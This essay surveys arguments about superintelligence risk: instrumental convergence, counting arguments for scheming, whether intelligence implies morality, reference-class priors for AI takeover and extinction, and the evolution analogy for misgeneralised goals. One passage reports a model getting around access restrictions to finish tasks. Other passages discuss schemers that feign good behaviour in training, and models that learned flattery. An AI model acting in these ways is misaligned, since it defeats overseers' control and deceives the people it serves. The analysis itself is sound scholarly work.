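In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get rich with very few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

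He then tests the thesis with a model. He represents an agent's desires by giving a number to each complete way the world might go, with higher numbers for worlds it likes better. To represent our ignorance, he draws the numbers at random. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it, and learning one tells you nothing about the rest. He assumes that the agent, which he calls Sia, is perfectly rational, and asks what it will probably do.

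Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, some biases appear. For example, suppose Sia can either shut itself down, which leads to a single ending, or stay on and then choose between two other endings. If the values Sia assigns to the three endings come from the same distribution, each ending has a one-in-three chance of being its favourite. Sia stays on unless the shutdown ending is its favourite, so it stays on with probability 2/3.

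This apparent survival instinct comes entirely from the number of endings on each branch. If the shutdown branch has two endings instead (Sia can shut down at once or send a farewell message first) and staying on has only one, Sia shuts down with probability 2/3.

Gallow illustrates the point with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger, with one chance in six of dying and further choices if it survives. In a small version, a survivor chooses between two endings, and the value of every ending is drawn at random from the same bell curve. Sia pulls the trigger about 65% of the time, compared with 67% if the gun were empty. The risk of death hardly matters because, when desires are random, Sia is as likely to be pleased by a world without itself as by any other.

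Gallow does confirm one item on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases, by finding that Sia usually keeps its desires. Keeping them lets Sia later choose whichever of two prizes it likes better, whereas changed desires would commit it to one, so there are again two possible endings against one. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, but no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

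### The defenders' reply

When Gallow posted his argument online, a critic replied that none of his models included an action like gathering resources or improving one's tools. Gallow's result about equal preference compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Nearly all the best plans could start with "improve technology" even if any two plans were equally likely to be the better one.

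In a toy example, an agent has ten moves to bring a counter from 0 to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Each move adds 1, unless the agent spends its first move building a machine that lets each later move add any whole number up to 10. The agent can reach any target up to 10 without the machine and any target up to 90 with it, so for 80 of the 100 targets, building the machine is the only way to succeed. Somebody who doesn't know the target should therefore expect the agent to build the machine.

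Gallow answered that two biases work in opposite directions in the critic's much larger example. More plans begin with the useful move, which favours it, but its results are harder to predict, which counts against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The critic replied that better tools would still be an obvious advantage even if you removed both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

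They disagree about which random desires are a fair model of an unknown agent. The toy agent cares only about where the counter stops, while Sia may care about every detail of history. You can't predict how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes another that differs by a single atom. Other readers found this unrealistic, since agents we know of tend to value similar worlds similarly. The critic seems to be right about an agent that cares about large or distant results and not about how it gets there. But Gallow also gives an example that doesn't depend on random desires. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

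### Promoting a goal, compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin challenges the argument in another way, by asking what it means to "promote" a goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals, so Bostrom's argument works only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

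Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. This avoids a problem with the natural definition, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose Artie is certain to get a job unless he does something to annoy the committee. Doing nothing is then the way to get the job, but it doesn't promote that goal under the natural definition, because doing nothing can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing.

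Bostrom's premise is then incomplete until we specify the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is having none, acquiring extreme resources does promote almost any goal. But an agent with that reason is dangerous only if those are its only two options, and people could prevent this by making moderate resources easy to get. If the alternative is moderate resources, a reason to acquire extreme ones would be more worrying, but for many goals the extra resources don't help. If you want to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. Sharadin also considers an account on which promoting a goal means making the world fit it more closely, and argues that the premise fails on that account too.

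Bostrom's example of an agent that counts paperclips partly answers Sharadin's objection. Each extra check makes it slightly more probable that there are 32 paperclips, so extreme resources are better than moderate ones for that agent, as long as getting them doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about. The gum buyer doesn't have time for extra checks. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that have deadlines or stop when a result is good enough, and weakest for those that keep maximising and have time to spare. Even when an agent has a reason to prefer extreme resources, Sharadin suspects it would usually be extremely weak.

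Real AI agents show a modest form of convergence. In the cases Anthropic published in October 2026, Claude got around access restrictions because they kept it from finishing a task. This is some evidence that capable agents with ordinary goals will remove obstacles, but none of the cases involved gathering resources without limit.

### Counting possible goals

Another argument is meant to derive a probability directly from the range of possible goals. According to this argument, most possible goals have no place for humans, and a superintelligence will in effect get its goal at random unless engineers manage to give it one from a very small set. The conclusion is that its goal will probably exclude us.

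Whether "most" possible goals are fatal to humans depends on how the goals are weighted. In an invented list, one goal is safe for humans and takes 10 binary digits to write as computer code, while 1,000 others are fatal and take 25 digits each. If every goal counts equally, the chance of the safe one is about 0.1%. But simpler goals may be easier for a system to acquire. If each extra digit therefore halves a goal's weight, the safe goal has a weight of 1/1,024 and the fatal ones have a combined weight of about 1/33,554, so the chance of the safe one is about 97%. The list alone doesn't determine which weights are right. The lengths also matter, and a real goal that is safe for humans might well be among the longest.

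Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a version of this argument that predicts scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument is that schemers could have many different final goals, so there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, and if each is equally likely, training should usually produce a schemer.

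Belrose and Pope object that training doesn't pick goals with equal probability. They compare the counting argument to one about overfitting, which happens when a neural network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Of the possible networks that fit the training examples, far more would get new cases wrong than right. If each were equally likely, trained networks would nearly always fail on new cases, but in practice they often do well. In a later comment, Belrose wrote that the counting argument fails once you reject the rule of giving equal probability to each possibility.

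Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose report on scheming they were criticising, welcomed the challenge but doesn't rely on equal counting. He prefers what he calls a hazy version of the argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Critics replied that the same reasoning would have led people to expect overfitting. A defender answered that people would have been right to worry about overfitting at first, because they had to work out how to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Developers can also catch overfitting by testing a network on examples they held back, but a competent schemer would pass such a test.

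Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned a goal that its trainers didn't intend, as people persuaded by counting arguments would expect. But when they put the coin elsewhere in about 2% of the training levels, the mistake became much rarer, although countless other unintended goals still fitted the data. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument is a reason to look for scheming, but the probability of scheming depends on which goals training favours, and we can't learn that by counting the goals that fit the data.

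### Would a smarter mind discover moral truth?

Hopeful people make the opposite inference, from intelligence to goodness. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Any mind that discovered them would want to follow them, strongly enough to override its other aims.
4. Following them would be good for human beings.

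Philosophers have argued over premise 1 for centuries, and no experiment looks likely to settle it. Armstrong leaves it aside for that reason.

Premise 2 assumes that the skill needed to find proofs and plans is also enough to find moral truths. Bostrom replies that grasping them might take some further faculty. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be brilliant at achieving his aims, such as arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

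The usual objection to premise 3 comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom doesn't need this claim, because even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have some other, stronger desire.

Some philosophers have tried to derive moral behaviour from agency itself. Armstrong cites a paper by Kornai that builds on Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, and so must claim a right to them. An agent that claims this right simply because it is an agent must, to be consistent, grant it to every other agent. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful, because a superintelligence could want its own freedom and act to preserve it without thinking that anyone owes it anything.

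Armstrong also points to the moral record of clever people. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist, ran Japan's lethal experiments on prisoners during the Second World War. These examples are enough to show that high human intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, though hand-picked cases can't show that the two are unrelated on average. Someone could still argue that much higher intelligence would guarantee goodness.

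People who accept the first three premises often take premise 4 for granted, even though a mind that discovered moral truth might conclude that humans should stop eating meat, give up most of their wealth, or cede their place in the universe to happier beings.

A clever agent might also treat people well only because doing so serves its goals. Sharadin notes that, on a common reading, Kant argued for helping others partly because limited beings will sometimes need help themselves, whatever they want. This argument uses instrumental convergence to reach a pleasant conclusion, but it depends on the agent being limited. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would stop as soon as something else served the goal better.

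A more modest hope is that an AI trained on human writing, by people who want it to be good, will come to care about morality. That may be true, but the prediction rests on how the AI was designed and what it inherits from humans, rather than on its intelligence. The evidence for it therefore has to come from the particular system and its training.

### Limits on every mind

Some claims hold for any mind because they rest on logic or physics. No intelligence will find two positive whole numbers a and b for which a² = 2b², because the Greeks proved that there aren't any. If nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation that starts from one planet can spread through at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years in t years. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of t, so ten times as long gives a thousand times as much space. An economy that needs twice as much matter every century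 will therefore eventually run short, whoever is in charge. Physical limits are a little less secure than mathematical ones, because a superintelligence might discover that present physics is wrong.

A less familiar limit comes from missing data. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss what they call identification problems, which don't shrink as a sample grows. Their example is an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of the people who answered supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of those approached had answered. If r is the share who answered, then

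overall support = r × (support among those who answered) + (1 − r) × (support among those who didn't)

The poll contains no information about the last quantity, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Approaching ten times as many people in the same way would make the 54.4% more precise but leave the range almost as wide.

Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer resemble people of the same age, sex and so on who do. A weaker assumption, that support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points, puts overall support between about 49.5% and 59.3%. But pollsters need evidence from outside the poll to justify the five points. With only the same answers, no other knowledge and no further assumptions, a superintelligence could conclude only that support is between 0.7% and 99.4%, the same range a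 person would get.

The same problem arises whenever people ask what would have happened otherwise. When a patient takes one treatment, nobody can observe how they would have done on the other. Randomised trials help because they assign treatments by chance, but in practice some patients drop out and others don't follow instructions. The limits that Bellot and colleagues placed on an agent's choices have the same form as the range for the poll.

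Dominitz and Manski go further and doubt that present kinds of AI will become better than people at finding credible assumptions to fill such gaps. The arithmetic doesn't establish this forecast. They allow that some future AI might develop a way of deciding under uncertainty that no human can now imagine. It might also avoid the problem by collecting different data, for instance by persuading the other 98.6% to answer.

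They count extrapolation (applying findings from one population to another) among the same problems. People who use today's AI systems as evidence about a superintelligence are extrapolating, so they too need an assumption about how much it could differ from those systems.

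## Reference classes and base rates

Insurers usually make money by extrapolating from past cases. Suppose a 25-year-old driver applies for a policy, and 60 of the 1,000 drivers of that age in the insurer's files made a claim last year. The insurer can estimate that she has a 6% chance of making a claim this year without knowing how she drives. The 1,000 drivers are a reference class, a set of past cases that the insurer groups her with, and 6% is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Forecasters call this taking the outside view. To take the inside view, the insurer would watch her drive and work out what was likely to go wrong.

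But suppose she also lives in a quiet town, where 3% of drivers made a claim, and owns a sports car. Among sports car owners, 11% made a claim. She belongs to all three classes. The insurer could look for 25-year-olds in that town who own sports cars, but there may be only four in the files, and if one of them made a claim, 25% would be a very unreliable estimate. Narrowing the class makes its members more like her but leaves fewer of them to estimate from.

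### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn gave a sharper example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people who try it and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. An English person with consumption belongs to both groups, so it is unclear whether they should go. As long as such people make up less than a tenth of each group, both statistics could be true whether Madeira benefits all of them or none. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

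The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Some philosophers define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and they have to decide which set-up the driver is in. Others define it as the support that evidence gives to a statement, and they have to decide which evidence to use. Others treat it as a credence, a person's degree of belief. They can escape the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then the insurer can't use their account to decide what to believe. If they add a rule that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use.

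Devanesan (2023) makes this point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Another philosopher had proposed that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a credence. Devanesan replies that doctors would still have to decide which facts about the patient should constrain that credence.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, although the tools can't solve it for one individual. Because an insurer has many customers, it may make up for charging one driver too little by charging another too much, and it can use each year's accounts to check whether its classes are any good. The first superintelligence would be a single case, so a forecaster couldn't balance errors across cases or check the choice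 of class against earlier results.

### Where the outside view has worked

Large building projects provide some of the best evidence for the outside view. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and rail projects cost about 45% more on average. So a city that expects a new railway to cost $1 billion would do well to budget for $1.45 billion, even if nobody can say what will go wrong.

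*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes similar results from psychology. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They told researchers that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline, which would have been the right forecast. In another experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so thinking about the details had made the forecasts worse.

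Yudkowsky compares these cases to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who has seen enough balls can predict the next one without knowing how the barrel works. The method succeeds with essays and railways because the next case resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resemble one another, and roughly the same forces (optimism, distractions, a deadline) act each time. Before using the method on a superintelligence, someone would need to establish that these conditions hold there too.

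### Rival classes for a superintelligence

A contributor to the discussion site LessWrong argued that people should dismiss belief in the singularity because it belongs with other "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". By this person's count, such beliefs have come true 0% of the time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early example. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and wrongly predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

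The record of zero successful prophecies is weaker evidence than it seems. If a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so any living person will find that all such prophecies have failed, however dangerous the world is. The count also depends on whose predictions are included. Anyone who expected in 1800 that machines would transform ordinary life would have been right, and including them would raise the count above zero.

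Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, puts the arrival of machine intelligence in the same reference class as the beginnings of farming and industry. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides the past into eras in which some quantity doubled at fixed intervals.

| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | |
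| Hunting | Population | 250,000 years | About 140 times |
| Farming | Population and output | 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 15 years | 60 times |

If the next change resembles the last two, growth will become 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson concludes that the world economy would then double in a week to a month, although dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He is less definite about when the change will come. The hunting economy doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times, and the industrial economy has doubled ten times, so a change may be overdue. Brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and a comparison with them would put the change around 2075.

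Hanson calls the earliest eras very speculative, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he admits that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers is "pretty poor". His series also gives only growth rates. He argues separately that robots would be unlikely to exterminate us, because wars happen between largely separate groups and robots would be part of our economy.

Three other reference classes for a superintelligence bear more directly on extinction: new technologies that looked dangerous, known threats to human survival such as asteroids, and arrivals of a more capable species. In the last class, humans are the more capable species, and other animals are in the position we would be in with a superintelligence.

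### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) tries to use these reference classes to estimate a prior, meaning a probability to start from before considering the details of AI. His estimates of the prior that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

For technologies, he went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that he could imagine threatening extinction. None of them caused it, but that doesn't make the probability zero. He used a standard formula,

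estimate = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of threatening inventions and k is the number that caused extinction. It treats the record as if it began with half an extinction and half a survival. His fifty-year figures correspond to about 9 categories of threatening invention, or about 81 separate ones. The categories give 0.5/10, or 5%, and the separate inventions give 0.5/82, or 0.6%. Both figures describe the same history. Because k is zero, they also depend heavily on the half extinction that the formula assumes, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating this class as an upper bound.

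Estimates for known extinction threats are far lower. His list includes asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons, nuclear war and climate change, and the highest estimated chance of extinction from any of them over fifty years is 0.056%. He expects this to be too low for AI because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might try to find the survivors.

Newly arrived species give the highest figures. About half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out in the millennia after humans reached them. But humans may be unusual among newly arrived species. Freitas-Groff knows of no other primate whose arrival drove other species extinct, so he also divides the 50% by the eight species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by the roughly 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%.

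He then has to decide how to compare fifty years of AI with the tens of thousands of years over which the megafauna died out. If AI acts no faster than a biological species, the human record implies practically no extinctions by 2070. If the amount of computation is what matters, fifty years of AI could be equivalent to that whole period, and the full 50% applies. He gives each view half the weight.

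Finally, he combines the classes using both a weighted average (the arithmetic mean) and a geometric mean of the odds, giving the most weight to species and the next most to known threats. Very small numbers have more influence on the geometric mean. If one class implies 10% and another 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5% and their geometric mean about 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

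The table shows how much some of these choices matter over fifty years. The species row uses the full 50%, before the adjustment for speed.

| Choice | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, or newly arrived species | 0.0054% | 6.7% | 1,200 |
| All primates, or humans alone | 0.11% | 50% | 450 |
| Geometric mean of all classes, or arithmetic mean | 0.032% | 3.75% | 120 |
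| Inventions counted singly, or by category | 0.61% | 5% | 8 |

Choosing between the two classes he trusts most therefore changes the number more than anything else in the table. The choice of average matters less, but someone who thinks one of the classes is right and doesn't know which has good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. If the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001%, the overall probability is about 5%. The geometric mean comes from work on pooling several forecasters' opinions, which is a different task.

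The range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is wider than the gap between the two means, and Freitas-Groff does not derive either end. He says single-digit or low double-digit probabilities fit the record well, and the human effect on megafauna is the only class that gives a much higher figure. But he recognizes that this exception could matter more than all the other classes, since humans are the most intelligent species in the set.

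His prior for AI control of the resources that humans now control is much higher, between 5% and 60%. Nobody has seen human extinction, but capable agents have often acquired resources. Humans use about half the world's land, and spending by American governments equals about 44% of the country's economic output. AI might also automate much of the economy if present trends continue. The choice of measure matters here too, because by his figures humans and their domesticated animals make up only 0.016% of the world's living matter.

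This second range combines shares of resources with probabilities that an invention transforms the world, and it includes outcomes that people might welcome, such as AI doing most of the work. One of the averages behind it also looks like a mistake. Freitas-Groff gives geometric means of 0.8% for the first ten years, 26% for the first fifty and 3.3% for all time, and the 26% can't be right if he used the same weights throughout. He describes the exercise as rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

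### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument answers the other's reference class with one of its own. To show how easy this is, he offers a class containing only the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggests that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious. If an AI rapidly improves itself and takes over, people will say afterwards that it was like the origin of life. If the economy speeds up as Hanson expects, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens they will compare the whole affair to biblical prophecy. None of these comparisons helps much with prediction, because each becomes obvious only once the outcome is known.

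Yudkowsky also objects that the new case may differ from every member of a class more than the members differ from one another. A student's next essay is about as similar to the earlier essays as those are to each other, but a machine that redesigns itself isn't that similar to farming. He would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

Hanson had anticipated this kind of reply in June 2008, when he warned that people usually explain why the present case is an exception. They had said that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies, whose shares then crashed in 2000. He recommended "an open mind, but a wary open mind". Anyone who claims an exception can fairly be asked to explain what is different this time, but the warning can't show that there is no exception. Hanson's own series consists of exceptions. A hunter who expected the population to keep doubling every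 250,000 years would have been right for almost two million years, but badly wrong after that.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson protested that he had never treated his projection as the end of the argument. He thought the two sides differed in how much they relied on surface features with known values or on longer chains of reasoning about hidden features, and that the question was how well grounded the concepts they used were. He suggested checking the track record of people who had used concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" to make predictions. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to list the events they were using as evidence, without labels, and thought that farming would then seem to imply very little about AI.

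Freitas-Groff finds the charge of reference class tennis informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His table does show this, but people still have to judge which classes are plausible, and they will probably judge partly by what they already believe about AI.

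### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was once enthusiastic about the outside view, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he proposes that people stop using the phrase. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments on planning support only the original use, but the shared name makes the others seem equally well supported.

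Kokotajlo accepts reference classes and the other methods where they fit, but he wants people to name the one they are using. He describes an analogy as similar to a reference class but with lower standards, because the examples can be few and the resemblance weak. By that description, much of what people call the outside view on superintelligence is analogy.

A critical reviewer replied that the phrase still marks a useful distinction, and that people should ask each other what they mean by it rather than ban it. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by his original proposal. Another reader agreed that the label had overstated the strength of Hanson's argument about farming and industry, but kept using it for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms. The moderate version seems enough, because people can expose the problem without a ban by asking "which class,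 and how many members does it have?"

### Whether any class is relevant

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all the proposed classes. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters of AI extinction are mainly uncertain about these two questions.

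They also concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class. Insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past data they use, which is accurate enough for setting prices. Choosing a class is harder in politics. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

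If it is a matter of degree, the newness of AI alone can't make the past completely uninformative about it. The extinction of the megafauna shows that a more capable species can wipe out others without intending to, which counts against the claim that this is impossible. But the difference in degree is large. An insurer's estimate moves by a fifth when the data change, while Freitas-Groff's moves by a factor of a thousand when the reference class changes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should present one figure from such a range as if it were an insurance rate.

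### Rival readings of technological history

Fisher and Severini trace disagreements like these to different views of how technology develops. They divide people into transformationalists, who think AI will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but use different models, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or a poor use of time.

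Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis reached opposite conclusions even though much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis's research. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. But he thinks a new technology takes over each time one levels off, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole is also an S-curve, and we are somewhere in the middle.

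The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is only 1% below its initial value. Early data can't distinguish the two curves unless we know where the ceiling lies. Modis himself misjudged a ceiling in 2005, suggesting that internet use would level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising.

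According to Fisher and Severini, every position in the debate assumes answers to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will keep outpacing the obstacles to it. They say that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. That seems too strong for the third question, because they cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and economists can check whether this continues as AI does more of the work. But they are right that the historical record doesn't determine which reference class AI belongs in. People can group it with farming or with overhyped inventions, depending on which of sudden accelerations or overhyped inventions they think history mostly consists of.

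### Four tests for a reference class

We can still ask whether a proposed class deserves trust. The insurer's class of 25-year-old drivers does well on four tests that the classes proposed for superintelligence mostly fail.

**Did the person choose the class before knowing what answer it would give?** Yudkowsky suspects that people often pick a class to fit a conclusion they have already reached. A forecaster could guard against this by writing down the membership rule first and having someone else count the cases. Freitas-Groff partly does so by using many classes and publishing his weights, although he set the weights by intuition.

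**Does the same process produce the outcome in each case?** Humans reached the Americas and Australia suddenly, and those continents seem to have lost a much larger share of their megafauna (62–80%) than Africa and Eurasia did (11–26%). If the suddenness caused the heavier losses, the reference class is better evidence about a rapid jump to superintelligence than about gradual progress. But unlike the animals, which had no part in designing humans, people will have some part in designing a superintelligence.

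**Are there enough members?** Hanson has two well-documented speed-ups, of 250 and 60 times. Suppose that the next one comes from exactly the same process. Any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one in size, so the chance that the next falls between the other two is only one in three. With n past cases, the chance that the next falls within their range is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

so it takes 19 cases to reach 90%. Even on Hanson's own assumptions, then, the next speed-up will more probably fall outside the range of 60 to 250 times than inside it.

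**Does the answer stay about the same when the definition changes slightly?** The insurer's estimate should hardly change if "drivers aged 25" becomes "drivers aged 24 to 26". But replacing "great apes" with "primates" divides Freitas-Groff's figure by more than fifty, and nothing about AI determines which class to use. Anyone who quotes a base rate for extinction by AI should therefore also give the rate for the nearest alternative class.

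## Arguments by analogy

A single case can be a good guide to another if people know why it turned out as it did, even though a reference class of one gives no useful base rate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds that might relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a structure similar to morphine's and made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also kill pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did.

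An argument by analogy starts from a feature of one case, the source, and infers that another case, the target, has it too. Schaumann's source was morphine and his target was meperidine. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which also describes how the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, and in Hesse's layout his argument looks like this:

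| Source: Earth | Target: Mars |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Supports life | May support life (the conclusion) |

Hesse cared most about how the features within each column are related. She required the known features of the source to be causally connected to the feature the argument transfers, and rejected an analogy if the target turned out to lack something essential to that connection. Reid's argument is weak by this standard because he had no evidence that having a moon or turning on an axis helps to produce life.

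Paul Bartha later loosened Hesse's conditions. On his account, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the transferred feature in the source, but the connection can be statistical or mathematical as well as causal. The target can differ from the source in any number of ways, as long as none is a critical difference, meaning one that would break the connection in the target.

Counting similarities can even give the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

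Some analogies show only that an idea is worth taking seriously. Darwin thought the resemblance between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals made his theory probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify testing it against the facts. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses analogy similarly when he imagines ants trying to align humans with the ants' interests. A superintelligence would probably have options that no human has thought of, so he can't give an example of one, but he can ask how well an ant's concepts would cover the options humans have.

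To get a probability from an analogy, we would also have to know how reliably the known features produce the transferred one, and how likely it is that something in the target prevents this. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formula for working this out, so we have to judge each analogy by the facts of its own case.

### Evolution and human desires

The best-known analogy in the debate about superintelligence compares AI training to human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares give it a central place in their book:

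1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants.
2. It produced people who want sex, sweet food and friendship, and who use contraception and artificial sweeteners.
3. AI training favours whatever changes to a network improve its score.
4. So training may produce a mind that wants things other than what its trainers scored it on.

| | Source: human evolution | Target: AI training |
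|---|---|---|
| What the process favours | Leaving more descendants | Scoring better |
| What it changes | Genes, which build a brain | The network itself |
| What went along with success | Sex, sweet food | Perhaps approval, or finishing tasks |
| What changed later | People invented contraception and sweeteners | The AI gains new abilities and options |
| Result | People satisfy the desire without the descendants | The AI may do something similar (the conclusion) |

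*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the causal connection. To store nuts as a deliberate plan for surviving the winter and having descendants, a squirrel would need a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, so the urge spread. Similarly, a liking for sugar was much easier to evolve than an understanding of nutrition. It had nearly the same effect for our ancestors, but that changed once people were clever enough to make sweets.

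So the claimed connection is that a process that selects for behaviour, whether or not it involves genes, will tend to produce whatever motive most easily causes that behaviour, and that the motive may cause different behaviour when the creature has new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI already shows the effect. Trainers often rewarded language models for flattering the user, and the models seem to have acquired an urge to flatter, even when the user is at risk of psychosis. But this example doesn't quite match the human one. If the score rewards approval, a flattering model is doing what the score rewards, and the trainers' mistake was their choice of score, whereas people who use contraception are doing something that natural selection penalises. The program that learned to run to the end of a video-game level instead of to the coin is a closer match, because it kept running past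 the coin when doing so no longer brought any reward.

### Does training act more directly?

Critics have looked for a difference between evolution and AI training that would undermine this analogy. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain, which goes through billions of steps of learning and then dies before evolution takes a single step. Nobody trains AI this way. The usual method, gradient descent, directly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers after each batch of examples. It might therefore remove an unwanted motive that natural selection would have left alone, because natural selection can only change the genes.

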